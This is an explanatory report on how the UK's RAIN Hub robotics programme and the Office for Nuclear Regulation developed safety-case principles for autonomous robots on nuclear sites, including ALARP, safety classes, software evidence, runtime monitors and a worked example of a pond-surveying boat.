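# How the RAIN Hub and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation approached autonomous robots

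## What must a robot's operator prove before using it on a British nuclear site?

The RAIN Hub (Robotics and AI in Nuclear) was a British university research programme that built robots for nuclear sites and studied how to show that such robots are safe. Barry Lennox, a professor of applied control at the University of Manchester, led it with public funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. According to Lennox (2021), the programme started in September 2017, had a budget of £12 million and included nine universities and a robotics centre of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. A further £2.5 million in April 2021 extended it by twelve months. Michael Fisher led its working group on safety cases. His Autonomy and Verification group at the University of Liverpool specialises in checking the behaviour of machines that make their own decisions.

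The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is the independent statutory body that regulates safety and security at the UK's nuclear sites. The organisation that holds a site's licence, called the licensee, has the main responsibility for safety and cannot delegate it. The licensee must therefore prove that a new robot is safe, even if a university designed the machine. At Sellafield in Cumbria, where much of the country's oldest nuclear waste is stored, the licensee is Sellafield Ltd. ONR's *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2018), a set of slides its staff presented to roboticists at a workshop in Manchester that September, explains what the regulator expected of a robot at the time.

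Licensees want robots because radiation keeps people out of many of the places that need work. Where people can enter, the public grant record, UKRI's *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear (RAIN)*, describes significant risks and very low productivity. *Professor Barry Lennox* (Donaldson) puts the estimate for decommissioning Sellafield at £136 billion over more than a century. For some of that work, people wear suits that depend on an outside air supply. *Sellafield safety incidents revealed in new ONR report* (Shield, 2026) describes an emergency evacuation at Sellafield in September 2026, when a breathing-air compressor and the back-up supply both failed during an entry in such suits.

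ONR told the 2018 workshop that it supported the work and could see how robots might reduce risk to workers, but that any robot would have to be demonstrably safe. A robot is also a hazard itself. The slides rank ways of controlling a hazard, from elimination down to protective clothing, and include the instruction "Don't go near the robot!" among the weaker options.

### The licensee makes the case

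British safety law mostly sets goals. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 obliges employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable" but lets employers choose how. The site licence also requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. ONR's inspectors use its published expectations, currently the *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2020), to judge whether the case is adequate.

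The duties to reduce risk and to have a safety case are law. The principles are mostly guidance to inspectors, and a licensee may depart from them if it can show that its own approach is as safe. Most of what follows is therefore what ONR expects to see rather than what the law requires.

A safety case is the set of documents in which the licensee describes what could go wrong, what prevents it, what happens if prevention fails, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. ONR expects the safety case to link claims, arguments and evidence clearly. A claim is a statement the licensee needs to demonstrate, and it is usually broken into sub-claims. The evidence is test results, analyses and records, and the argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is enough to support the claim.

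ONR also warned the roboticists about safety cases that exist only on paper. Its example was the RAF Nimrod that crashed over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 servicemen. The aircraft's safety cases had not identified the danger of fuel pipes running close to hot ducts. The slides list the faults of bad safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and no input from the people who operate the equipment. In June 2026, ONR issued new guidance meant to restore safety cases to what its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes as their original purpose, "a practical tool used by dutyholders to manage risk".

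The central claim in any safety case is that risk is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP, the everyday name for the legal duty. The licensee weighs the money, time or trouble a further safety measure would take against the risk it would remove, and may leave the measure out only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the gain. The test comes from a 1949 court judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. ONR's current guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, summarises it as two questions, what more the licensee could do and why it should not do it. The licensee's ability to afford the measure does not count. ONR also expects licensees to consider any new risks that a safety measure introduces. For example, a robot that spares a worker a radiation dose might knock over a container.

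Licensees normally demonstrate ALARP by following relevant good practice, meaning established standards and methods that have proved sufficient in similar circumstances. They rarely do it by calculating costs against benefits. "Good" means good enough to satisfy the law, which can be less than the best available. Approved codes of practice carry the most weight, followed by regulators' guidance, other written standards, and unwritten industry custom. None of this is compulsory, and relevant good practice has no basis in legislation, as ONR repeated in a 2026 policy quoted in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026). Relevant good practice is also less helpful in novel situations, such as the use of a robot that chooses its own actions, and ONR then treats it as a starting point for a more detailed demonstration.

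### How reliable the equipment has to be

The amount of evidence required depends on what the equipment is for. The licensee first lists the safety functions, which are the things that must happen for the site to stay safe, such as removing heat or preventing a build-up of gas, and puts each one into a category. Category A functions play a principal role in nuclear safety, category B functions make a significant contribution, and category C covers the rest. The slides give a rougher version, in which A involves a risk of death and B a risk of significant exposure. The category depends on how bad failure would be and how likely the site is to need the function. Having several back-up systems does not lower the category, because it applies to the function rather than the equipment.

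The equipment then gets a class from 1 to 3, according to how much the function depends on it. ONR attached these figures to the classes in 2018:

| Class | Role of the equipment | Probability of failure on demand | ONR's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principal means of a category A function | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ | Primary reactor shutdown system, reactor pressure vessel |
| 2 | Significant contribution to category A, or principal means of category B | 10⁻² to 10⁻³ | Back-up reactor cooling, secondary shutdown |
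| 3 | Any other contribution to a safety function | 10⁻¹ to 10⁻² | Hand and foot monitors, emergency lighting |

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that equipment fails when the site needs it. A class 3 device may fail between once in ten and once in a hundred demands, and a class 1 device at most once in a thousand. For equipment that runs continuously, the same numbers are failures per year.

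ONR is wary of claims beyond the top of this scale. When a system relies on duplicated parts, a single shared fault can disable all of them. Under the principles, the best supportable figure for such faults in a simple system is one failure in 100,000 demands. For complex or novel systems, the figure may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000, and one in 1,000 only just reaches class 1.

Class also affects which standards apply. Class 1 and 2 equipment should follow codes written for the nuclear industry or other appropriate national or international ones. For class 3 equipment, the licensee can use a general industrial standard if no nuclear one exists. The slides describe class 3 equipment as typically a commercial product that the licensee has shown to be suitable.

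### Evidence for software

Failure probabilities are hard to establish for software because it does not wear out like a valve, and a mistake in the code can go unnoticed until an unusual input triggers it. ONR accepts that computer-based safety systems are usually too complex for traditional methods of reliability assessment. Principle ESS.27 therefore sets out a different procedure, based on two kinds of evidence.

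"Production excellence" concerns how the developers built the system. They should follow current standards for safety software, work under a modern quality management system and test every function. The tests include verification, which checks each stage of development against the requirements set by the stage before, and validation, which checks the finished hardware and software against what the system is supposed to do. People who did not specify or design the system should carry out the validation. After installation, a further demonstration should show that the system works with the plant.

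In "independent confidence building", a team with no ties to the suppliers examines the finished software, preferably by different methods from those the developers used, and reviews the production process and the testing programme. ONR highly recommends statistical testing, which uses many trials to support a numerical reliability figure. If the production process has weaknesses, the licensee can compensate with other measures but must justify them in the safety case. These requirements increase with the reliability the licensee needs to claim.

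ESS.27 covers safety systems, which step in when something has gone wrong. Equipment that runs the plant from day to day comes under separate principles for "safety-related" systems. These are less detailed and mainly require evidence that hardware and software meet appropriate standards. However, they include the assumption that nobody can guarantee a modern complex control system will never act when it should not. The licensee must therefore treat major failures of that kind as possible starting points for an accident, and show that they will not trigger the safety systems too often or push them beyond their limits.

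That only works if the fault in the control system doesn't affect the safety system. ONR therefore expects a safety system to be physically separate from other systems and to share no equipment or services with them (principle ESS.18). For a robot, the slides show autonomous control handling the task and looking for the best way to do it, with manual control as well in some designs. The protection system takes over once the robot reaches a safety limit.

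ONR conceded that this might be difficult in a robot and that designers might "have to get creative". Its slides then work through designs for a motor with an angle sensor, roughly the contents of a robot's joint. In the first version, one industrial controller does everything. The next separates control from protection inside that controller. The following versions use two controllers, which at first share an angle sensor and then have one each. A later version moves protection to a different kind of chip, which reads a torque sensor and works a brake, so protection no longer depends on the control system's measurement or motor. Further versions add more sensors and brakes. The designer can always add another layer, and ONR's next slide is about when risk has become ALARP. ONR advised knowing what the next improvement would be, because only then can the licensee argue that it is not practicable.

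### The silo crane

The slides also contain a worked safety case, which ONR labelled hypothetical and simplified. Tim Parkes of ONR presented it, according to the programme of the RAIN Hub's *Workshop on the Future of Nuclear Robotics Safety Cases* (2018). In the example, which involves no autonomous robot, an operator above an old waste silo uses a purpose-built crane to lift out intermediate-level radioactive waste. A programmable controller on the crane governs its movement.

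The main danger is hydrogen. If it collects in the silo and escapes suddenly, it could ignite and breach the structure that contains the waste. Three measures guard against this. Passive ventilation stops pressure from building up. Argon, an inert gas, fills the silo during retrievals to make the hydrogen less likely to burn. A programmable device made from commercial components limits how deep the crane's grab can go, to stop it from digging craters in the waste, presumably because a crater could free trapped gas all at once.

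The top claim is that the risk from hydrogen is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Three sub-claims support it: there are enough independent barriers, each barrier's class matches its importance, and the evidence for each barrier is adequate.

Preventing a hydrogen accident is a category A function. The ventilation is the principal means of prevention and gets class 1, the argon gets class 2, and the grab limit gets class 3. ONR says this is because the ventilation is the most reliable of the three and the grab limit the most complex. The ranking follows the principles' general preference for passive measures over automatic ones, and for automatic measures over those that people have to start. A vent with no moving parts has few ways to fail, and an engineer can check for most of them.

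A rough calculation, which is not in the slides, shows how little the design's safety depends on the software. If the three barriers are fully independent and each only just meets its class, all three would fail together about once in a million demands (10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹). If the grab limit never worked at all, the figure would still be one in 100,000. These figures somewhat understate the risk, since real barriers are seldom fully independent.

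Even the lowest class requires both kinds of evidence. For production excellence, ONR asked for an auditable trail through the stages of development, the use of a modern accepted standard, evidence of the techniques applied, and thorough verification and validation traceable to the original specification. For independent confidence building, it asked for an analysis of the source code, independent tests of the running system that reveal no dangerous failures, and a study of how each hardware component could fail. Analysing the source code of a commercial product may be difficult because the licensee has to get the code from the manufacturer.

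### Changes to the principles since 2018

The 2018 slides cite the 2014 edition of the principles. ONR reissued that edition in January 2020 with typographical corrections and updated references to legislation, so ESS.27 and the other principles described here have not changed in substance.

A full revision is close to completion. ONR (2025) announced it in September 2025 and planned to publish it in summer 2026. Instead, the draft went out for consultation on 27 July 2026, and comments closed on 18 September. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

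The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps categories A to C and classes 1 to 3 with nearly the same definitions, though licensees may use other schemes. A much shorter principle, EDS.21, replaces ESS.27. The terms "production excellence" and "independent confidence building" are gone, but their substance remains: good standards and quality management during production, then independent assessment of the process and the resulting design. EDS.21 does not mention statistical testing. It does include an option that could suit robots, dividing a safety function between two systems that use different technologies so that neither has to be as reliable on its own. For control and protection, the draft's wording is "adequate separation", which is looser than the present instruction to share no equipment or services.

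The new principle also refers to "programmable" instead of "computer-based" safety systems. ONR (2026) explained that the wider term includes devices such as field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose internal logic the designer configures. In its 2018 slides, ONR moved the robot joint's protection to this kind of chip. Under the draft, a licensee could not avoid the software principle by doing the same.

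## What did the workshops and the joint white paper conclude?

Between 2018 and 2022 the RAIN Hub held four workshops on robot safety, and its researchers wrote a white paper with ONR staff. According to the RAIN Hub's report on its second year, the nuclear industry had come to see regulators and worries about safety as a barrier to robots.

The first workshop, at which ONR explained safety cases, took place in Manchester on 11 September 2018. ONR helped to organise it and sat on the RAIN Hub's steering committee. In its introduction to the day, the RAIN Hub was more concerned with how approval works and what evidence to collect for it than with building the robots. ONR offered its conditional support and answered that a framework for demonstrating a robot's safety already existed. It announced no separate rules for autonomy in its slides. ONR added that a robot would also need a security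 case covering cyber security. It warned against relying on an "air gap", meaning no connection to other networks, because robots need maintenance and software updates.

### Four robots and their hazards

The second workshop, in Manchester on 12 April 2019, dealt with particular robots. Six people from ONR took part, along with site operators, suppliers, robotics companies and academics. Matt Luckcuck, a computer scientist in Fisher's Liverpool group, organised the event with Fisher. His *Workshop Report* (2019) describes how the participants split into four groups and each took one robot. They first discussed its present hazards, then imagined that it had become autonomous.

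The UK Atomic Energy Authority brought MASCOT, a pair of remote-controlled arms for maintaining and cleaning the inside of the JET fusion reactor at Culham when it was off but still too radioactive for people to enter. An operator outside moved a matching pair, the arms in the reactor copied the movement, and the operator felt some of the force on the grippers. MASCOT could do a few things by itself, such as return to a home position.

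Two of the robots were laser cutters under development. At the National Nuclear Laboratory, the operator could plan a whole cut or choose only its start and end and let the software plan the path between them. The operator could watch a virtual run before the real one. Interlocks kept people out while the laser was on or the arm was moving, and the laser could fire only when it pointed at a reinforced plate. Sellafield's cutter would do more without direct intervention. It would scan a piece of waste, plan the cuts from the scan, cut the piece up on a rotating table and put the parts in a drum. A "fuse curtain" would shut off the power if the laser cut outside the safe area.

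The fourth case came from the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. It was developing an entirely remote-controlled robot arm to replace human hands in a glovebox, a sealed container with built-in gloves for handling radioactive material. *Robotics Safety Philosophy* (Wallwork and Ross, 2019), AWE's slides for the workshop, lists the doses that people could receive if nothing prevented or reduced an accident. A release of breathable material would give a worker at the glovebox between 20 and 350 millisieverts, or 18,800 if the containment exploded. An accidental nuclear chain reaction would give 11.3 million. The usual legal limit for a British radiation worker is 20 millisieverts a year. For an operator in a remote control room, the release would no longer matter and the chain reaction would give about 100 millisieverts.

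Nearly all of that gain comes from keeping people at a distance, which remote control is enough to achieve, so autonomy needs some further justification. The participants suggested that an autonomous robot could work faster and around the clock, and would not tire or stray from the procedure. Some thought this consistency could even simplify the safety case. On the other hand, if a site depends on such a robot and it fails, people may have to go back into the area it was meant to keep them out of, and the failure may have made that area more dangerous.

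Many of the hazards also arise when people do the work, such as a bad cut or mishandled material, so Luckcuck thought the existing precautions were a useful starting point. But they don't cover everything. A robot arm may be able to break through older containment, which was designed with human strength in mind. Heat and force can also warp the inside of a fusion reactor, so an autonomous version of MASCOT that relied on an old map might steer an arm into a wall.

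### Distrust of software

The discussion of safeguards was mostly about physical ones, such as interlocks and barriers. Luckcuck noticed that software hardly came up, although even a remote-controlled robot depends on it. He reported that most nuclear operators, by default, made no safety claims about software and assumed it would fail. He saw this mindset as a large obstacle to autonomy, and thought that changing it would require a difficult cultural shift.

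He also described a "stand-off" in which people believed that nuclear operators did not want autonomy and that ONR would not readily permit it. This seemed to have stalled even semi-autonomous systems until very recently. Other barriers were fear of job losses and the age of many nuclear buildings, which could make them difficult and costly to adapt.

This is one organiser's report of a discussion, with no count of how many operators held each view. Luckcuck's field is software verification, so he had reason to notice its absence. But AWE's slides support him on the main point. Wallwork and Ross planned to protect people by using interlocks, access controls, sensors and procedures to keep everyone out of the area while the robot worked. Safety systems inside the robot, including force sensors and software limits on its joints, would count only as "defence in depth", an extra layer behind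 the main protection.

ONR accepts safety claims for software if the evidence is good enough, as with the grab limit in its silo crane example, though it is also reasonable to design a dangerous plant on the assumption that software will fail. Its published position gave little support to the belief that it would refuse autonomy. Operators had a more practical reason for reluctance, because they have to produce the evidence and the workshop found that relevant good practice for autonomous systems was still being developed.

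### The later workshops

The RAIN Hub's report on its third year describes a January 2021 workshop on the verification and regulation of remote inspection, held jointly with the ORCA Hub, a sister programme for offshore robots. ONR, Lloyd's Register and the oil company Total attended. Nick Hawes of the University of Oxford presented RAIN's robots. According to Hawes in *Robotic Inspection for the Nuclear Industry*, one of them was CARMA, a radiation-surveying robot that became the first fully autonomous robot on the Sellafield site in May 2019. That was a month after the Manchester discussion, so the stand-off was not total. Hawes still listed site operators' confidence in robotics and AI among the major challenges.

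The fourth workshop took place at Culham on 16 March 2022. According to RAIN's page for it, "some, but not all" of the perceived difficulties of autonomy "have substance". The page gives the robot Vega, at Dounreay in Scotland, as an example of an easy case. Its safety case was relatively simple because the only significant hazard was contamination of the robot itself. Chris Anderson of the University of Manchester presented an example safety case for an autonomous robot, and Luckcuck presented the white paper. The page still lists the workshop's report as "TBA", so there is no published account of what the participants concluded.

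### What the white paper is

Discussions at the first two workshops prompted the white paper, *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, which the RAIN Hub published on 14 June 2021. Luckcuck, Fisher and Louise Dennis from the universities wrote it for developers, with Steve Frost, Andy White and Doug Styles from ONR. They describe it as an "add-on" to existing standards for robots, control systems and safety-critical software, which give no guidance on autonomy. It is not an ONR requirement, and a licensee cannot satisfy the regulator simply by citing it. In his Culham slides, *Developing Guidelines for Autonomous Systems in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck (2022) called it a basis for "further consultation and discussion".

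The white paper defines an autonomous system as one that can make decisions without human intervention, and it uses vacuum cleaners to explain how such a system differs from simpler machines. An automatic cleaner follows the same path every time, while an adaptive one might spend longer on the dirtiest area. An autonomous one could decide not to clean because someone is asleep.

Decisions of that kind need a new approach to checking, but they also provide an opportunity, because engineers can examine a program's reasoning in advance, which is impossible with a human operator's. How far they can do so depends on the design, so the white paper recommends choosing a method of autonomy as one would choose a programming language for a safety-critical system, with ease of verification as a main criterion. One suitable method is to write the decision-making part as a set of possible actions, each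 with conditions that must hold before the robot may choose it. Engineers can check such rules far more easily than the statistical patterns inside a machine-learning system. The white paper recommends using opaque machine learning only where it is necessary.

The university researchers Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022) were firmer about this in a later article, *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?* They wrote that strong mathematical analysis may be impossible for low-level decisions such as classifying an image. For high-level choices about what the robot does next, they wrote that transparency and strong verification are possible and "should be considered essential".

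### Where to check, and how

Nobody can check every part of a complex robot with the most demanding methods, so the white paper recommends working out how important each component is to safety and using those methods on the most important ones. For instance, a part that limits the robot's speed or force deserves more scrutiny than most. ONR's safety classes are based on the same idea, but here developers apply it to the components within one robot. Engineers call this a mixed-criticality approach, though the white paper mostly avoids the term because "criticality" has another meaning in the nuclear industry.

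To check the system, they recommend combining three kinds of evidence, following *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2016). The first is formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a model of the system has some property. One common technique is model checking, in which a program examines every state the model can reach. If the property is that the arm never moves while the door is open, the program looks for any sequence of events that would break this rule. The check is exhaustive only for the model, which may leave out something that matters in the real robot.

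Simulation can include more detail and run many tests, but it only samples the possible situations. Physical experiments use the real machine, but cost, time and safety limit how many engineers can run. Because the three methods have different weaknesses, engineers can use each to check the others. If the robot does something in a physical test that the proof ruled out, either the model or the robot is wrong, and the engineers correct it and repeat the work. Agreement among the methods gives more confidence than any one of them could, unless they all share the same mistaken assumption about the site.

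### Can simulation find a robot's faults?

Early physical tests of a robot can be dangerous, so much of the evidence may have to come from simulation. The white paper cites a French study of robot navigation to show that even a crude simulation is useful. According to the white paper, 33 bugs occurred during a field test, and the researchers could reproduce all but one in simulation.

The study itself supports a weaker claim. In *Can Robot Navigation Bugs be Found in Simulation?*, Sotiropoulos, Guiochet and colleagues (2017) examined 33 bugs in the software that steered Mana, an outdoor research robot in Toulouse. They found the bugs by going through fewer than 400 recorded changes to the software and picking out the repairs. Their basic simulator left out inertia, slippery ground and the reaction between wheels and soil. They reproduced 11 of the bugs, judged another 21 reproducible in theory,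 and judged the last, which involved mechanical vibration as the robot turned on the spot, not reproducible.

The 21 include ten memory leaks and one similar programming error, which the researchers set aside because ordinary code-checking tools can find them. Four more were in a function that no longer existed, three needed a sensor that the simulator lacked, and three depended on unrealistic settings. None of these is evidence that simulation fails, but the "32 of 33" figure combines successful reproductions with expert judgement. The researchers were also reproducing known bugs, which is easier than discovering new ones.

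In a later experiment that was closer to that harder test, the same laboratory tested Oz, a weeding robot, in simulation while the manufacturer tested it in the field. LAAS-CNRS's *Software testing of stand-alone systems* reports that the simulation matched most of the failures seen in the field well and revealed one new problem, which the manufacturer confirmed. The simulation also produced some failures that would not have happened in a real field.

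Both studies concern robots that navigate open ground. A nuclear robot that cuts or grips things depends more on contact, force and the condition of the material, which are hard to simulate well. The one Mana bug that could not be reproduced was a physical effect of this kind. The studies support using simulation early and extensively, but not as a replacement for physical tests, and the white paper recommends both simulation and physical testing.

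### Governors and monitors

None of these methods will work for some components. The usual example is a neural network that recognises objects in camera images, since nobody can list every image it might receive. The white paper recommends that developers estimate the network's worst-case error rate, test whether small changes in an image alter its answer, and use an architecture in which its errors cannot lead directly to unsafe movement.

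In that architecture, the machine-learning component is connected to the motors only through a "governor", a simpler component that engineers can analyse. The governor checks the machine-learning component's output before the robot acts on it. For example, it might stop the arm from moving if a separate distance sensor detects an obstacle, even though a network has classified the path ahead as clear.

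A runtime monitor does a similar job for a component or the whole robot. It compares what the robot is doing with what the specification allows, and if the two differ it can record the fault, alert a person or put the robot into a safe state. The monitor should be simpler than the thing it watches, and the white paper suggests running it on separate hardware so that one fault does not disable both. In one example, a monitor tracks the robot's position and stops it within a buffer zone around a physical wall. Engineers set the width of the zone from the robot's reaction and braking time at full speed. Monitors can also watch for changes in the surroundings that make the robot's internal map wrong, which was the worry about MASCOT.

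This resembles the separation of control and protection that ONR asked for in 2018, so the safety argument need not depend on the robot's most sophisticated component. It works best when the safe limits are easy to state and measure, such as speed, force or position. It helps less when safety depends on the robot correctly interpreting its sensor data. If a network mistakes one kind of waste for another, a monitor that measures only the arm's position will not detect the error. The white paper asks developers to define the goal and the safety properties of any unpredictable component beforehand, and for a task like sorting waste, writing those definitions may take most of the effort.

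### Tasks, remote control and learning

Monitors and proofs both need a statement of what the robot is supposed to do. The white paper calls for a definition of every task, including the conditions that must hold before it starts, the steps, the expected result, the ways it might fail and how the robot should recover. For a laser cutter, one starting condition might be that the clamps are holding the waste. Developers should begin with how human operators currently do the job safely, and ask the operators, because actual practice may differ from the written procedure. Developers should also be able to trace each requirement through the design to the finished robot, which the white paper describes as crucial for any organisation that has to justify using one.

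The white paper predicts that autonomy will arrive in stages. A site would start with a remote-controlled robot and give the software a few tasks or decisions at a time. For the most safety-critical tasks, the software could at first only advise, with a person making the decision. The site should at first keep its existing physical barriers as a last line of defence. Remote control should remain as a backup, so that people can operate the robot or make it safe if the autonomous software fails. Because this backup is part of the system, developers must also show that its communication link is adequately safe.

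The white paper advises developers to avoid learning systems that keep changing their own behaviour after deployment "unless absolutely necessary". It gives no detailed reason, but one may be its principle that developers should assess every change to software or hardware against the original design and verification evidence. If a robot keeps learning, the evidence gathered before deployment may no longer describe it. A network that learns during development and then stays fixed does not have this problem.

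The strictest principle is that people should come near a robot only after a demonstration that it cannot harm them "under any circumstance, including failures". Taken literally, this goes beyond the ALARP test, which accepts some remaining risk. It would be hard to prove for software of any kind, and easier for a robot that is too weak or slow to hurt anyone. For a powerful arm, the practical consequence is to keep people out, as AWE had already concluded.

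The paper also recommends that developers include ethical hazards in their assessments, such as the risk that monitoring the robot becomes surveillance of the workers.

The white paper recommends formal methods for the most important components but does not specify how much evidence of each kind would be enough for a given safety class. It also leaves open who would be legally responsible for a failure when a robot no longer has a clear "user". The RAIN Hub's report on its third year calls the white paper's principles "abstract" and lists more concrete guidance as the next step, including step-by-step guides to development and verification, standard designs for autonomous systems that engineers can verify, and worked examples of methods that industry has been slow to adopt.

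## Can an autonomous robot pass under the existing safety principles?

Chris Anderson's example safety case, presented at Culham in 2022, applied the regulator's principles to a particular autonomous robot. He then wrote it up with Louise Dennis, one of the white paper's authors. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) concluded that autonomy is not necessarily a barrier to using a robot on a British nuclear site. ONR and Sellafield Ltd commented on the safety case, but no licensee submitted it for regulatory approval, and ONR made no decision on it.

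### A boat on a fuel pond

No suitable real deployment came up in time, so Anderson and Dennis used a hypothetical boat that surveys a pond more than 10 metres deep holding spent reactor fuel. They based it very loosely on Lilypad, a real autonomous vessel for nuclear ponds. Because the boat does not exist, several parts of the safety case that should cite documents about it contain only placeholders. Readers can judge whether the argument would work with good evidence, but not whether anyone could produce that evidence.

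Anderson and Dennis thought that hazard analysis was probably the most crucial step, and that it must cover the robot in its particular task and location. Their boat might splash water with its propellers, break down where nobody can retrieve it, or encounter a hydrogen explosion at the pond's surface. They worked through only one hazard, a collision with the pond or its contents. In his slides for Culham, *Safety Cases for the use of Autonomous Systems in Nuclear Environments*, Anderson (2022) described the result as a damaged lining and a leak of radioactive liquid from the top 5 centimetres of the pond.

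They assumed this would give someone a dose of less than 2 millisieverts, a tenth of the usual annual limit for a radiation worker, though a real licensee would calculate the dose for its own site. They thought the same approach would work for doses up to 20 millisieverts. That is still far below the doses from the worst accidents AWE listed for its glovebox, so the example is weak evidence about robots whose failure could kill.

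Before designing a safeguard, a licensee should check whether it needs one. Anderson suggested that calculating the boat's kinetic energy, ½mv², might show that the boat could not damage the pond. In an invented example, a 20-kilogram boat moving at half a metre per second has 2.5 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a one-kilogram bag of sugar that has fallen 25 centimetres. If the pond's lining can withstand that, the quality of the boat's software does not matter for this hazard. The safety case for Vega, the remote-controlled robot at Dounreay, similarly treated collision as a hazard that needed no mitigation.

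Anderson and Dennis assumed, for the sake of the example, that collisions did need a safeguard. They distinguished barriers that prevent an accident from barriers that limit its effects. The pond already had some barriers that limit effects, including an outer containment large enough to hold the leak and protective clothing for workers within 10 metres of the edge. The safety case relies on prevention, and they offered two alternative designs for this, Method 1 and Method 2.

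### Method 1: whiskers and a switch

In Method 1, whiskers like a cat's surround the boat. When one touches an obstacle, it presses a small switch, which opens the contacts of a safety relay and cuts the power to the propellers. This guard contains no software and is separate from the boat's sensors and controls, as ONR prefers in its principles.

This simplicity makes a reliability claim possible. An engineer can list the ways the guard might fail, such as a broken whisker, a stuck switch or relay contacts that have welded together, and test for each of them. None of these faults depends on whether a misread image, a programming error or a cyber attack sent the boat towards the wall. In each case, the whisker touches the wall and the power goes off. The licensee can therefore estimate how often the guard will fail when needed without predicting what the AI will do.

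However, the AI affects how often the boat needs the guard. Suppose the guard fails once in 1,000 demands and the AI steers at the wall ten times a year. The boat would then hit the wall about once a century. Anderson's slides give a target of less than once in 10,000 years for an accident with a dose of 10 millisieverts. If every collision caused such a dose, this guard would meet the target only if the AI made its mistake less than once a decade. The pond's smaller dose would presumably allow a looser target, but the licensee still has to make some claim about the AI. Anderson and Dennis wanted a minimal claim that the guard would not operate too often, because frequent stops would wear out the parts and tempt operators to ignore or disable the guard.

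The main disadvantage is that the whiskers can only stop the boat, and someone may then have to retrieve it. An intelligent boat might steer around an obstacle or reverse away from it. The design also relies on the assumption that stopping is safe, which is reasonable for a boat, since it will float, but less so for an arm holding a heavy load over a waste container.

Anderson recommended the same solution, a simple guard around the robot, for robots bought off the shelf or borrowed from a research laboratory. A guard is easier because the licensee would find it very difficult to show that such a robot had been built and independently checked to nuclear standards, and a good record elsewhere "in general never provides enough confidence".

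The safety case needs more than a guard. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy wrote for ONR, points out that if every possible output of an AI component is harmless, a random number generator in its place would be harmless too. Limiting the outputs can help show that the risk is tolerable, but to show that it is ALARP, the licensee must also explain why AI is preferable to a conventional component. Anderson and Dennis avoided this problem by assuming that an earlier comparison of options had found an autonomous robot necessary. In a real case, with remote control as the alternative, that necessity could be one of the harder things to prove.

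### Method 2: letting the software steer away

Method 2 lets the boat avoid the obstacle by using two sources of information about what is ahead. One is an image classifier, a machine-learning program that the boat also uses to navigate. The other is a separate collision sensor, which could use ultrasound or laser light. Engineers would develop this sensor under a conventional standard for safety software.

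The collision sensor and the classifier feed a "one-out-of-two" vote, in which a warning from either is enough to make the boat take avoiding action. The boat misses an obstacle only if both fail to detect it. If the sensor misses one obstacle in 100, the boat misses no more than that, however poor the classifier is, and fewer if the classifier detects some that the sensor misses. The licensee can therefore base its reliability claim on the sensor alone. The arrangement causes more false alarms, because a mistaken warning from either source will also make the boat turn. The engineers would also have to show that a faulty classifier cannot block the sensor's signal.

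Anderson and Dennis made no safety claim for the classifier because they considered one infeasible at the time. Figures in Adelard's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier study for ONR, support that judgement. Even in ideal conditions, the best object-detection programs rarely found more than 90% of the objects in a single image. A system that misses one object in ten would only just reach class 3, the lowest safety class. Taking more pictures might not help much. In a test on videos of pedestrians, one of the better programs found about 76% of the people in individual frames, but 22% of the people went mostly undetected throughout, which suggests that it kept missing the same ones. Adelard calculated that a majority vote among five sensors, each 90% reliable, would be right 99.1% of the time, but only if the sensors fail independently. Sensors trained on the same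 incomplete data may all miss the same object.

When either source raises a warning, a rule-based controller decides what to do. It reads the sensors, picks a rule whose conditions hold, acts on it and starts again. One rule might be to turn left if there is an obstacle ahead and clear water to the left. Because people wrote the rules, engineers can use model checking to search for any situation in which the boat receives a warning but fails to avoid the obstacle.

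Anderson and Dennis had in mind a tool from an academic framework called MCAPL. It checks the program's actual code instead of a model of it, running the code to find each next state. But the proof starts from the sensor's signal, so it cannot show that an ultrasonic sensor will detect a thin pipe. The sensor needs its own evidence, and the controller's hardware needs an analysis of how its parts might fail.

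The boat must also make the right decision in time. The authors knew of no tool that could check time limits on actual code, although some could check them on a model. They suggested adding a timer that would trigger a default action if the boat took too long to respond. That action could be cutting the power, so the more sophisticated design may end up doing the same thing as the whiskers.

Anderson and Dennis were "reasonably certain" that a licensee could use Method 1 now. They thought Method 2 would be feasible in the medium term and attributed the delay to the tools rather than the methods. MCAPL is university software that depends on the programming language Java, whereas a licensee would want a language and operating system designed for safety-critical work.

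Their explanation fits the controller better than it fits machine learning. Method 2 works because an ordinary sensor can detect a wall, but there may be no such substitute for a network that sorts waste by sight. The existing principles are sufficient when the safety claim rests on a separate guard. When the claim rests on the autonomy itself, better tools might be enough if the system follows written rules, but a trained network poses a different problem.

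### Where machine learning strains the principles

In its 2021 study, Adelard went through the Safety Assessment Principles one by one. It found the principles "strong" but thought the guidance beneath them would need interpretation before anyone could apply it to machine learning. The problems are clearest with ESS.27, which calls for evidence of good production and independent checking.

ESS.27 calls for tests of every function, which is possible only if someone has defined them. Developers often use machine learning because they cannot write a complete definition. Instead they supply thousands of labelled pictures, which become the specification in practice. Adelard asked how an independent team could check a specification that exists only in the training data. The principles contain a good deal about data on plant and equipment but little about training data.

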